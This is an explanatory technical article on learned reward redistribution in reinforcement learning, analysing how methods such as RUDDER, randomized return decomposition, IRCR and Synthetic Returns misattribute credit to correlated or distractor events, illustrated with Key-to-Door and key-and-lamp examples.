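# Spurious and misattributed credit in learned reward redistribution

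## Delayed rewards and the models that redistribute them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. These rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. Reward redistribution techniques address this delay by training a second model to estimate how much each step of an attempt contributed to the result. The program then receives those estimates as rewards along the way. Because the second model usually learns only to predict results, it can reward events that accompany success without causing it.

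Long delays are common outside games. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of molecular design, where the property of interest can be measured only after the whole sequence of modifications. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) deals with recommendation systems, where a podcast suggested today may affect whether a listener is still active months later. The problem of deciding which earlier decisions deserve the credit for an outcome has been called credit assignment since Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961.

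### A task with a single reward

Many papers on credit assignment use Key-to-Door, a small grid game. In the version from *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter et al., 2021), the player spends 15 steps in a room with a key, then 60 steps in a room with apples, and then has up to 10 steps to open a door. Opening the door gives a reward of 5, but the player can open it only after picking up the key. Each apple gives a reward of 1 in that version. If apples instead give no reward, the game's only reward comes at the end.

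The *agent* is the program that plays the game. At each step it is in some *state* (where it stands, what lies around it, whether it holds the key) and takes an *action*, such as moving left. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of the game. The *true return* is the sum of the rewards that the game itself gives over an episode, which is 5 if the door opens and 0 otherwise. The 5 is a *delayed reward* because the action that made it possible came about 70 steps earlier.

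Many algorithms shrink rewards according to their distance. They multiply a reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The discounted return from step $t$ onward is then

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$ nothing shrinks.

A *value function* gives the expected return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onward when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. For example, suppose picking up the key is a single decision, there is no discounting, and the current policy takes the key in half of its episodes and opens the door in 80% of those. Taking the key is then worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, leaving it is worth 0, and the value at the start is the average of the two, 2. The agent learns by changing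 its policy to raise the expected return. Here that mostly means taking the key more often, which the agent has to discover from a reward that arrives 70 steps later.

### Why delay makes learning slow

Temporal-difference learning, the most widely used way to learn values, corrects the estimate for each state using the estimate for the next one. In its simplest form, information about the door travels back one step per update. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates such methods need to correct their initial bias grows exponentially with the number of delay steps.

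Monte Carlo learning avoids the chain by waiting for the end of the episode and averaging whole returns. This increases variance, because each return reflects everything that happened after the action, relevant or not. If the apples are again worth 1 each, the return varies with the number of apples collected, and the agent needs many episodes to distinguish the key's contribution from that noise.

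Discounting does not help much either. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 5 shrinks to about 0.003 over 70 steps. At 0.99 it keeps about half its size, but so do the unrelated rewards in between, and Raposo and colleagues note that a high discount factor is not generally an advantage in this game. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that methods that use closeness in time as a stand-in for causation will rate the aimless steps just before the goal above picking up the key. Closeness in time may be a tolerable approximation for an agent that already plays well, but an agent that is still exploring wanders a great deal between the decisive action and the reward.

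Reward redistribution replaces the late payment by payments at the steps responsible for it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define the ideal version exactly: at every step, the redistributed reward still to come should be zero on average. The agent can then judge an action by averaging the reward that directly follows it. They show that, for a given policy, this ideal holds just when the expected reward at each step equals the change in action value since the step before,

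$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where both action values refer to the original task with its delayed reward.

In the key game, the expected return is 2 before the agent acts, so the redistributed reward for the first step is 2. Taking the key raises the expected return to 4 and earns another 2. Opening the door earns the last 1, so the rewards sum to the full return of 5. An agent that takes the key but fails at the door gets 2, 2 and −4, which sum to 0. Once the agent has the key, its expected future redistributed reward is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0$. The redistributed reward for the apples is always 0.

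### How the models arrive at credit

The agent doesn't know the true action values, so it must use a *credit model* (any learned model that estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome) in their place. Existing models differ in what they fit and in how they derive credit from the fitted model.

RUDDER uses a *return predictor*, an LSTM (a neural network with a memory for sequences) trained to forecast the final return at every step of the episode. The redistributed reward at each step is the new forecast minus the previous one, and these differences add up to the final forecast. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives the training loss in compact form as the squared error of the final forecast plus a weighted average of the squared errors of the forecasts along the way.

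Randomized return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, makes no running forecast. It fits a reward function $\hat{R}(s,a)$ so that its sum over the steps of an episode comes close to the true return $R_{\text{ep}}(\tau)$, which means minimising

$$\Big(R_{\text{ep}}(\tau) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat{R}(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

on average over past episodes $\tau$, each with $T$ steps. Since long episodes make the full sum expensive, the method evaluates a random subset of $K$ steps and scales the result up by $T/K$.

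The simplest scheme assumes that all steps contribute equally. IRCR, which Gangwani, Zhou and Peng published in 2020, makes this assumption and assigns each state-action pair a reward equal to the average return of the past episodes in which it occurred. Ren and colleagues show that their method reduces to IRCR, apart from a division by the episode length, when $K = 1$ and all episodes are equally long.

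Synthetic Returns, from Raposo and colleagues, associates past states with later rewards. The model predicts the reward at each step from the current state and a sum of contributions $c(s_k)$, one for each earlier state $s_k$. A learned gate controls whether the sum contributes to the prediction at that step. After training, $c(s)$ serves as the credit for being in state $s$, however much later the reward arrives.

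For language models, the steps are pieces of reasoning or actions, and a model that scores each step is called a *process reward model*. If the individual steps are not labelled, the model has to learn from final outcomes, such as whether the answer was right. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's redistribution to segments of a reasoning trace with an outcome reward of 0 or 1. Estimating the value of every segment by sampling would either be too slow for training or force the method to use fewer, coarser segments.

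Two recent methods use a language model's prior knowledge for ordinary control tasks. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaRe, in which GPT-4o writes code that condenses states and actions into a few task-related quantities, and a second network uses these quantities to fit step rewards to the return. Corcoll and colleagues go further by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the record of an episode and asking which earlier events explain the outcome, without fitting returns at all.

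All of these methods except the last learn from how the contents of episodes are associated with their returns, and quite different divisions of credit can fit the same returns equally well.

### What makes credit spurious

Calling credit spurious requires a standard for the right amount. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) takes its standard from the statistics of medical treatments, where the effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. An agent usually has more than two actions, so the paper compares an action with what the policy would normally do in the same state. This comparison gives the *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which was already in use in reinforcement learning. For taking the key, the advantage is $4 - 2 = 2$.

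As Pan and colleagues state, plain averages can be read as effects only if the agent observes the environment fully and there are no confounders, meaning variables that influence both an event and the return. Where these conditions may fail, the safe way to define an effect is by intervention. An experimenter stops the episode at the step in question, forces a different action, lets the same policy choose all later actions, and averages the true return over many repetitions, then does the same with the original action. Credit for an event or action is *spurious credit* if changing that event or action does not change the expected true return.

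Suppose the agent plays some episodes thoroughly and others carelessly. In the thorough episodes it picks up the key, collects many apples and often opens the door. Apples and success therefore occur together, and a model that predicts returns may well give the apples credit. But if the agent were forced to walk past every apple and otherwise behaved the same, the door would open just as often. Collecting apples is a *distractor event*, one that happens alongside the cause, or between the cause and the reward, and has no effect on that reward.

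Whether credit is spurious depends on the policy that plays the rest of the episode. As Pignatelli and colleagues note, picking up a key is useless if the policy does not then open the door. Credit for the key can therefore be spurious early in training and correct later, even though the game has not changed.

An action's credit also depends on what the action is compared with. Pan and colleagues use a toy environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1, "down" gives 0, and neither choice affects anything later. The advantage of "up" is 1 minus the probability that the policy chooses it: 0.5 for a policy that picks at random, 0.1 for one that chooses "up" 90% of the time, and 0 for one that always does. Yet replacing "up" with "down" lowers the return by 1 in every case. An advantage of zero may only reflect that the policy always takes the same action, so the test for spurious credit has to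 specify a replacement action and try it.

A model can credit the wrong event, as with the apples, or credit the right event at the wrong time, and these errors have different remedies. The key stays visible in the agent's state for the rest of the episode, so a model could assign the reward for it at step 40, while the agent is crossing the apple room. Episodes with the key would still collect more reward than episodes without it, but the reward would go to whatever move the agent happened to make at step 40, and the reward for deciding to pick up the key would again be delayed.

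Luck can also be mistaken for skill. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) give the example of two people who each choose lottery numbers, one of whom wins a million. The winner's choice led to the prize, but in a fair lottery both choices had the same expected reward. They treat the environment's randomness as the actions of a second player, "nature", and split the return into the average return, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of nature's actions.

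The key game has the same feature if the one failure in five happens because the lock jams at random. The −4 in the earlier calculation is then bad luck, and the agent would receive it at that step even if the model forecast the return perfectly. Over many episodes, these penalties and the small gains from the times the lock works cancel out, but over a few episodes they may not, and an agent might learn to avoid doors.

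### Keeping the true return or replacing it

The harm a mistaken credit model can do depends heavily on what happens to the original reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list "disturbing spurious reward signals" among the possible side effects of redistribution. They add a *residual correction*, which is a final reward equal to the true return minus everything the model has already assigned. If the model wrongly assigns 3 for apples in an episode that ends at a closed door, the correction is −3 and the total is 0, the true return. Without discounting, the rewards in every episode then sum to the true return, and the best policies remain the best under conditions stated in their proof. Corcoll and colleagues also preserve the total, by dividing the environment's reward among the events that the language model identified.

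Raposo and colleagues train their agent on $\alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t$, a weighted sum of the learned credit and the game's own reward. Credit for a distractor event is therefore added to the true return, and no later term subtracts it. In the Atari game Skiing, the best setting was $\beta = 0$, so the agent learned from the credit alone.

Randomized return decomposition and LaRe replace the true reward by design. The true return trains the credit model, and the agent then trains only on that model's output. Until new episodes correct the model, it keeps assigning 3 to apples, and the agent is rewarded for filling its basket even if it never touches the key.

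## Correlated events that fitted returns cannot tell apart

A model fitted to returns can assign 3 to apples because training compares only the sum of its step rewards with the episode's return. Too much credit at one step can cancel too little at another, as long as the two steps continue to occur in the same episodes.

### Many splits of one total

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study this problem in its simplest form. Their agent receives one score per episode, much as a passenger might rate a whole drive by a self-driving car and not each turn of the wheel. For every episode $i$ they count how often each state-action pair occurred and collect the counts in a vector $d_i$. If the vector $r$ holds the unknown step rewards, the return $R_i$ equals $d_i \cdot r$ plus noise. The estimate of $r$ minimises

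$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R_i - d_i \cdot r\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the least-squares objective for fitting step rewards that add up to the return, with a table of rewards instead of a neural network. The last term, a ridge penalty with $\lambda > 0$, favours small rewards and guarantees a single solution. That solution may still be wrong because, as Efroni and colleagues note, one cannot in general reconstruct the individual rewards from their sum.

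Suppose the only reward in a game is 1, given at the end of the episode if the agent picked up a key. In every episode so far, the agent has either picked up the key and switched on a lamp once, or done neither. Let $x$ be the credit for the key and $y$ the credit for the lamp, with zero for all other steps. A successful episode then contributes an error of $(1 - x - y)^2$, and an unsuccessful one contributes nothing. Every pair with $x + y = 1$ fits perfectly, including 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, 0 and 1, and even 5 and −4. Only the first pair is correct, since forcing the agent to leave the lamp off would not change the return. More episodes of the same kind would not help identify it, because each successful one adds the same equation.

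Something other than the data has to determine the split. The ridge penalty makes the shares equal. After 100 successful episodes with $\lambda = 1$, the key and the lamp each get 100/201, just under a half. But this equality depends on how the game divides events into steps. If switching on the lamp takes two identical steps, a very small penalty gives the key 0.2 and each lamp step 0.4, a total of 0.8 for the lamp.

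Without a penalty, the starting values of $x$ and $y$ determine how credit is split between the two events. The error has the same slope in both, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and their difference stays constant. A model that starts at 0.3 for the key and −0.1 for the lamp ends at 0.7 and 0.3. In a neural network, the split will also depend on how easily the network can pick out each event from its input.

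Efroni and colleagues prove an error bound that shows exactly what more data can and cannot fix. Write $e$ for the difference between the estimated and the true step rewards. With high probability,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i \cdot e)^2 + \lambda \lVert e \rVert^2 \le \ell_n^2 ,$$

where $\ell_n$ grows only very slowly with the number of episodes. Suppose the estimate is too high by $c$ for both events. Each of the $n$ joint episodes then adds $4c^2$ to the left side, so $c$ must shrink as episodes accumulate. Now suppose it is too high by $c$ for the lamp and too low by $c$ for the key. The sum is zero, only $2\lambda c^2$ remains, and the bound never tightens. Ren and colleagues cite this analysis when they write that a well-fitted model should approach the underlying step rewards. In the key-and-lamp data that holds for the two credits added together and fails for each one alone.

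More elaborate objectives can have the same problem. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, treat each step reward as a random draw with its own mean and spread. To score a step, they subtract sampled rewards for all the other steps from the return and compare the remainder with that step's mean. They show that ordinary least squares is the special case with a fixed spread and no sampling noise. They intend the method to capture dependence between steps, but in their Gaussian version the means enter the loss only through their sum, so the loss is still the same whether the credit goes to the key or the lamp. Once the total fits, the loss keeps falling as all the spreads shrink together, so the model can assign almost no uncertainty to an arbitrary split.

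Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, cut each episode in two at an arbitrary step and require the scores of the two parts to add up to the return. The reward for a step is how much adding it raises the score of the episode so far. One advantage they claim is that the many possible cuts supply extra training relations. In the key-and-lamp game, however, a cut before or after both events leaves them in the same part, which must score 1. A cut between them only requires the scores of the part with the key and the part with the lamp to add up to 1, so no cut determines either score alone.

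When fitted returns cannot distinguish correlated events, the ambiguity comes from the episodes rather than from any particular loss. Claims that a learned causal graph identifies the true step rewards must therefore assume that the data contain no such events.

### Episodes that separate the two events

If returns contain no noise, one episode in which only one of the two events occurs is enough to determine $x$ and $y$. If the agent takes the key, leaves the lamp off and still receives 1, the new error term $(1-x)^2$ forces $x = 1$, and the earlier episodes then force $y = 0$. An episode with the lamp on, no key and a return of 0 gives the same result through the term $y^2$.

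A penalty slows this down. With many joint episodes and $m$ episodes that contain only the key, the ridge estimate for the lamp is close to

$$y \approx \frac{\lambda}{m + 2\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 1$, the lamp's credit falls from 0.5 to 0.33 after one key-only episode and to 0.08 after ten.

Noise in the returns slows learning further. Suppose the key leads to the reward only 80% of the time, so the returns of episodes with the key have a standard deviation of 0.4. The model can learn the lamp's contribution only by comparing joint episodes with key-only ones. With four key-only episodes, the standard error of that comparison is about 0.2, even if there are thousands of joint episodes. A large replay buffer (the store of past episodes from which the model learns) therefore does not prevent misattribution if nearly all of its successful episodes contain the same events.

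The agent can also go looking for the missing episodes. One algorithm from Efroni and colleagues chooses the policy with the highest estimated return plus an exploration bonus. The bonus is large for policies whose mix of events the data have measured badly:

$$\ell_n \sqrt{d_\pi^\top A^{-1} d_\pi}, \qquad A = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I ,$$

where $d_\pi$ is the expected count of each state-action pair under policy $\pi$. After 100 joint episodes with $\lambda = 1$, a policy that does both things again gets a bonus of about $0.10\,\ell_n$. A policy that does only one of them gets about $0.71\,\ell_n$, seven times as much, so the algorithm has a strong incentive to try the lamp alone.

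When the algorithm knows how actions change the state, its total shortfall against the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. But finding the policy with the highest bonus-adjusted return is computationally hard, so the paper also gives algorithms that need less computation and explore by randomising the estimated rewards. The deep-learning methods below mostly explore by making the agent's actions somewhat random, so they separate the key from the lamp only if the agent happens to do one without the other.

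### Companions by chance

An event can match success by chance, even if it has no link to success in the game. Suppose the model is fitted to ten episodes, five of them successful. An irrelevant event that occurs in each episode with probability one half has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring in exactly the successful ones. Among 5,000 such independent events, about five will match the successes perfectly, and a least-squares fit cannot distinguish them from the key. With a ridge penalty, the key gets at most one sixth of the credit if five other events match it, and usually less, because the thousands of imperfect matches also receive some credit.

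Exact matches soon become rare, and after 30 episodes even one among the 5,000 events would be very unlikely. Weaker correlations last much longer. With 100 episodes, the correlation between an irrelevant event and success is typically about 0.1 in magnitude, and the strongest of 5,000 such correlations will usually lie between 0.3 and 0.4. The model can also combine many weakly correlated events into a perfect fit instead of relying on any single one, because it has 5,000 adjustable rewards and only 100 returns to match.

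Ren and colleagues call return decomposition ill-posed because a data set contains far fewer returns than steps. Episodes in their simulated locomotion tasks last up to 1,000 steps and yield one return each. An episode of the Atari game Pong can exceed 20,000 steps. They warn that some step rewards that minimise the error in predicted returns may be of little use for training a policy. Counting steps overstates the problem somewhat, because a neural network gives similar rewards to similar states, so the rewards cannot all vary independently. Many different sets of step rewards can still fit the returns, and the methods differ in how they select one.

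### Equal sharing rewards companions by construction

IRCR, the equal-sharing scheme, doesn't try to work out which step mattered. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, derive it by changing the agent's objective. Ordinarily the agent maximises the expected return of its own episodes. They replace the return of each episode with the average return of past episodes that cross it, meaning that they share at least one state-action pair with it. Crossings at later steps count less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. After rearrangement, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the average return that IRCR assigns:

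$$\hat{R}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{\tau \ni (s,a)} R_{\text{ep}}(\tau),$$

where the sum runs over the past episodes $\tau$ that contain the pair $(s,a)$, and $N(s,a)$ is their number. In practice the method first rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1. The paper describes this as a "non-committal" assignment, natural when nothing is known about the structure of the task.

If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula gives each step the success rate of the episodes that contain it. In the original key-and-lamp data, both events get the full 1, while a step common to all episodes gets the overall success rate. Least squares could in principle have given the lamp no credit, but equal sharing has to give it some because the formula doesn't account for whether the key already explains the success.

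Separating episodes therefore help much less than before. Suppose the data contain 100 successes with both key and lamp, 100 successes with the key alone and 200 failures with neither. Unpenalised least squares now gives 1 to the key and 0 to the lamp. Equal sharing still gives 1 to each, because every episode with the lamp succeeded. Adding 100 failures with the lamp alone lowers the lamp's credit under equal sharing to 0.5. A step that occurs in every episode gets the overall success rate, which is now 200 out of 500, or 0.4, so the lamp still gets 0.1 more than such a step. This surplus disappears only when the lamp appears in the same proportion of failures as of successes.

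An example by Gangwani and colleagues shows that credit also depends on the agent's past behaviour. The agent chooses first between $a_1$ and $a_2$, then between $a_3$ and $a_4$. The return is 3 for $a_1$ followed by $a_4$ and 1 for every other sequence. If all four sequences are equally common, $a_1$ and $a_4$ each get a credit of 2, and the other two actions get 1. The best sequence therefore gets the most credit, as the agent needs. But after $a_2$, $a_4$ still gets 1 more than $a_3$ even though both lead to a return of 1, so the extra credit is spurious. If the best sequence makes up 70% of past episodes and the others 10% each, the credit for $a_1$ and $a_4$ rises to 2.75, although the return for each sequence is the same as before.

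The scheme is crude, but it worked well in the paper's experiments. Gangwani and colleagues took simulated robots that normally receive a reward at every step, withheld those rewards until the end, then gave their sum. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, learned nothing useful from the final sum alone. With equal sharing, it learned faster than the other methods compared, over five random seeds. Equal sharing also raised the average score of another algorithm, TD3, from −123 to 6,844 on HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot runs forward.

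These tasks favour equal sharing, however, because the final sum consists of small contributions from many steps, and neighbouring steps often contribute similar amounts. Xiao and Jiao measured the correlation between rewards at consecutive steps in later versions of such environments. It was 0.92 in Hopper, 0.88 in Walker2d and 0.54 in HalfCheetah, but only 0.01 in Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target. If neighbouring steps deserve nearly equal rewards, sharing the return equally among them loses little. Success in locomotion is therefore weak evidence about the key game, where a single step deserves all the reward.

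Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that if past behaviour gets stuck in one part of the environment, the averages may become "deceptive" and trap the agent in a poor policy, although they did not see this in their experiments.

### Between equal sharing and least squares

Randomized return decomposition samples $K$ of an episode's $T$ steps to save computation, but Ren and colleagues show that the sampling also changes which step rewards the method prefers. A subset gives a noisy estimate of the model's total, and the expected squared error of a noisy estimate is the squared error of its average plus its variance. The training loss therefore equals the full least-squares loss plus

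$$T^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}\big[\hat{R}(s_t,a_t)\big] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

averaged over episodes, where the variance is taken across the steps of one episode. At $K = T$ the extra term vanishes and full least squares remains. At $K = 1$ the penalty is at its strongest, which is why the method then reduces to equal sharing divided by $T$. Values in between trade an accurate total against even rewards.

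The penalty cannot tell the key from the lamp, since it depends only on how uneven the rewards are. It also weakens the evidence from episodes that separate them. Suppose successful episodes last 1,000 steps, half of them contain both events and half only the key, and all other step rewards stay at zero. Minimising the loss then gives the following credits:

| Steps sampled, $K$ | Credit for the key | Credit for the lamp |
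|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

With all 1,000 steps, the key-only episodes fully determine how credit is split between the key and the lamp. With 64, the paper's default for locomotion, the lamp receives almost as much credit as the key, even though half of the successes happened without it. A small subset rarely contains both events, so the fit rarely has to divide credit between them. Both credits are small because most subsets contain neither event. A real reward model could also credit the ordinary steps around these events, so the table shows a tendency and does not predict what a trained network would do.

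Spreading reward evenly helped in the tasks that Ren and colleagues tested. Over 30 runs per task, the version with the variance penalty beat the one without it in most of the locomotion environments. The learned reward at each step also correlated strongly with the distance the robot had just moved forward. When the researchers varied $K$ from 1 to 128, relatively large values generally did better, though beyond the default of 64 only HalfCheetah, which has the longest average episodes, gained noticeably. As with equal sharing, the penalty suits these tasks because the robots earn their reward a little at a time. When the reward depends on an isolated cause such as the key, the same penalty pulls the model away from the correct answer.

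### Synthetic Returns and the Key-to-Door test

Synthetic Returns fits the reward at each step instead of the return of the whole episode. Raposo and colleagues train the model to minimise the squared difference between the actual reward $r_t$ and the prediction

$$\hat{r}_t = b(s_t) + g(s_t)\,\big(c(s_0) + c(s_1) + \dots + c(s_{t-1})\big).$$

The baseline $b(s_t)$ predicts the reward from the current state alone. In the key game it can account for apples, since each apple gives its reward when the agent collects it. At the door, the current state may not show whether the agent took the key, so the baseline can predict only an average, and the sum of contributions $c(s_k)$ from earlier states must supply the difference. The gate $g(s_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, opens at the door and can stay closed elsewhere, so that the contributions do not have to account for every other reward. Because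 $c$ takes only one state as input, the agent can compute the credit for picking up the key immediately, well before it reaches the door.

The design assumes that each state contributes to a single later reward. The loss does not fix the scale of the credit, because a gate of 1 with a contribution of 5 gives the same prediction as a gate of 0.5 with a contribution of 10. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that the loss also does not determine which state gets the credit when several earlier states predict the same reward. For example, if a lamp always accompanies the key, only the sum of their contributions affects the predicted reward at the door.

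As a possible remedy, they suggest fitting the states in stages, so that the first state explains as much of the reward as it can, the second explains what is left, and so on. This would give a definite answer, but one determined by order. Whichever came first, the key or the lamp, would get all the credit. They did not test this variant. For Atari Skiing, they did fit the baseline before the past states, which reduces competition between present and past but not among the past states.

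Their simplest experiment separates a rewarded event from states that can also occur without it. In the Chain task, an agent starts in the middle of a row of 17 states and moves left or right for 10 steps. It earns a reward of 1 at the end if it visited a trigger state seven places to the right of the start. Every successful episode passes through the six states before the trigger, but an agent can also visit all six and turn back without earning the reward. The learned credit was high at the trigger and close to zero at the other states.

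Key-to-Door adds unrelated rewards, from collecting apples, during the delay between the key and the door. Raposo and colleagues trained each kind of agent with four random seeds. The ordinary agent learned to collect the apples but did not reliably pick up the key. The agent with synthetic returns learned to do both and to open the door. In the paper's example episodes, credit rose sharply when the agent took the key and stayed near zero through the apple and door phases.

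The test shows that the method can pass over frequent, immediate rewards and find an earlier event that matters. It is much weaker evidence about spurious credit, because apples don't correlate with the door reward. They are scattered at random, the phase lasts 60 steps whether or not the agent has the key, and the baseline can account for the reward they give, so nothing in the data favours crediting them for the door reward.

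Two further versions of the game have the same limitation, because they change the rewards but leave the irrelevant events uncorrelated with success. In one, the door gives no reward but ends a penalty of 1 per step. In the other, the agent chooses between two keys that lead to losses of different sizes. The method solved both, and in the first its credit again rose at the key.

A harder version would add a lamp to the apple room that lights up whenever the agent arrives with the key. Breaking the lamp would not affect the door, so any credit for its light would be spurious by the intervention test. With perfect overlap, any split of the 5 between the key and the lamp, including all 5 on either one, would give the same loss. An experimenter could then make the lamp fail in 10% or 50% of the episodes with a key and measure how quickly its credit falls.

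## Errors and shortcuts inside the return predictor

A return predictor can misplace credit even when its training data contain episodes that separate the key from the lamp. Training brings its forecasts close to the return, but credit depends on how the forecast changes from one step to the next. An error that hardly matters for the forecast can be large compared with that change.

### How forecasts become rewards

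Suppose a six-step game gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent picked up a key at step 3, and 0 otherwise. The current policy picks up the key in half its episodes. In an episode with the key, the true expected return is therefore 0.5 for the first two steps and 1 from step 3 onward. A slightly inaccurate RUDDER predictor might forecast 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0. The reward in the last column is the whole first forecast at step 1 and the change from the previous forecast at each later step.

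| Step | True expected return | Forecast | Correct reward | Reward from forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (key) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Both reward columns add up to 1, but the key gets 0.1 too little, an irrelevant move at step 4 gets −0.1, and two other irrelevant moves get a total of 0.2. RUDDER's residual correction does not fix these errors because the last forecast is right, so the correction is zero.

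Write $g_t$ for the forecast at step $t$, $q_t$ for the true expected return and $e_t = g_t - q_t$ for the error. Then

$$g_t - g_{t-1} = (q_t - q_{t-1}) + (e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The first bracket is the correct reward (which can include good or bad luck) and the second is the error. A constant error cancels, so a predictor that is 0.1 too high at every step gives correct rewards from the second step on. A predictor that alternates between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low has the same squared error, and therefore the same training loss, but its rewards are 0.2 too high or too low at every step after the first.

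Prediction errors unrelated to the agent's actions average out over many episodes, but systematic errors do not. If a network always predicts too low a return when the agent is in a particular corridor, it lowers the reward for entering the corridor and raises the reward for leaving. RUDDER's simplest learning rule values an action using only the reward that directly follows, so it would teach the agent to avoid the corridor.

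Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a correction for this. They train another estimate, $\kappa_t$, of the redistributed reward still to come after the reward at step $t$, which should ideally be zero. Adding $\kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1}$ to each reward moves misplaced amounts back to the correct steps. If the forecasts in the table recurred in every episode with the key, $\kappa$ would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0 after steps 3 to 6, and the corrected rewards would match the correct column. But the agent also has to learn $\kappa$, so the correction depends on the accuracy of a second set of predictions.

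### Explaining away

A predictor can also predict every return correctly and give the key no credit. The agent's state shows whether it holds the key, so the last state of the six-step game reveals the result. A network that uses only that state might predict 0.5 for five steps and then jump to 1. The agent would then receive the second half of the reward at the end, as late as it did before redistribution.

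Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*, when later states account for the return and the predictor misses the earlier action that caused it. It happens because reinforcement learning usually defines states so that the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. The last state must therefore record everything earlier that affects the final reward. Once the predictor has that record, detecting the key pickup can't improve its last forecast.

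Their remedy is to feed the network differences between consecutive state-action pairs, written $\Delta_t$, instead of the states themselves. If the state contains a bit that switches from 0 to 1 when the agent takes the key, the difference is 1 at that step and 0 at all others. The LSTM must then store the event when it happens if it is to forecast the return at the end. For this to work, they assume that the differences are mutually independent:

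$$p(\Delta_t \mid \text{all other differences}) = p(\Delta_t).$$

The assumption that no difference reveals what happened at another step is strong, and Key-to-Door violates it. The door can open only if the agent has picked up the key, so the door opening reveals the earlier pickup. Even with differences as input, a network could therefore leave its prediction unchanged at the pickup and update it only when the door opens.

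The training loss offers some further protection. In the Atari version of RUDDER it is

$$L = L_m + \tfrac{1}{10}\,(L_c + L_e + L_a),$$

where $L_m$ and $L_c$ are, as before, the squared errors of the last forecast and of all forecasts on average. $L_e$ trains the network to predict its own output ten steps ahead, and $L_a$ covers extra targets such as the reward over the next 50 frames. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, $L_c$ and $L_e$ push the network to store an important event as early as possible, even if later states record it too. The pressure from $L_c$ is fairly weak, however. In the six-step episode, the network that waits until the last step pays about 0.013 more through this term than a perfect predictor would. The errors in the table cost less than 0.001.

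The Atari network receives the current frame as well as the difference between frames. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the LSTM still has to track the accumulated reward because the game states do not contain it. If a frame displays the score, the LSTM can again take the shortcut of reading the accumulated reward from the frame.

### Why a recurrent network might err less

A feedforward network predicts the expected return from the current state and action alone, so it starts from scratch at every step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that its prediction errors then appear as rewards even when the true expected return has not changed.

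An LSTM should produce fewer spurious rewards. It learns to store an event only when the event is strong evidence that the expected return has changed, so by default its forecast stays the same and the step gets no credit. It can also reuse stored events, which tends to make its forecasts more accurate. Finally, consecutive forecasts come from almost the same memory, so their errors are similar and largely cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other.

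Correlation between consecutive forecast errors can substantially reduce the error in each reward. If forecast errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and consecutive errors have correlation $\rho$, the error in each reward has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This is $1.41\sigma$ when the errors are uncorrelated and $0.32\sigma$ when their correlation is 0.95.

The Atari network's design follows the same reasoning. Each memory cell updates its content by

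$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the new input and the gate $i_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of it enters. There is no forget gate, so stored information persists. The gate starts with a bias of about −5, which leaves it roughly 0.7% open. Even that can add up: over 500 steps, inputs of the same sign could contribute as much as three fully admitted ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this slow build-up the drift effect and use negative biases to limit it.

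These arguments make it plausible that there are fewer errors, but they don't measure how many remain. One observation supports the claim about cancellation. The researchers first tried to use an LSTM directly as a value function and failed. On one of their artificial tasks, RUDDER solved the task using differences between forecasts while the forecasts themselves were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function.

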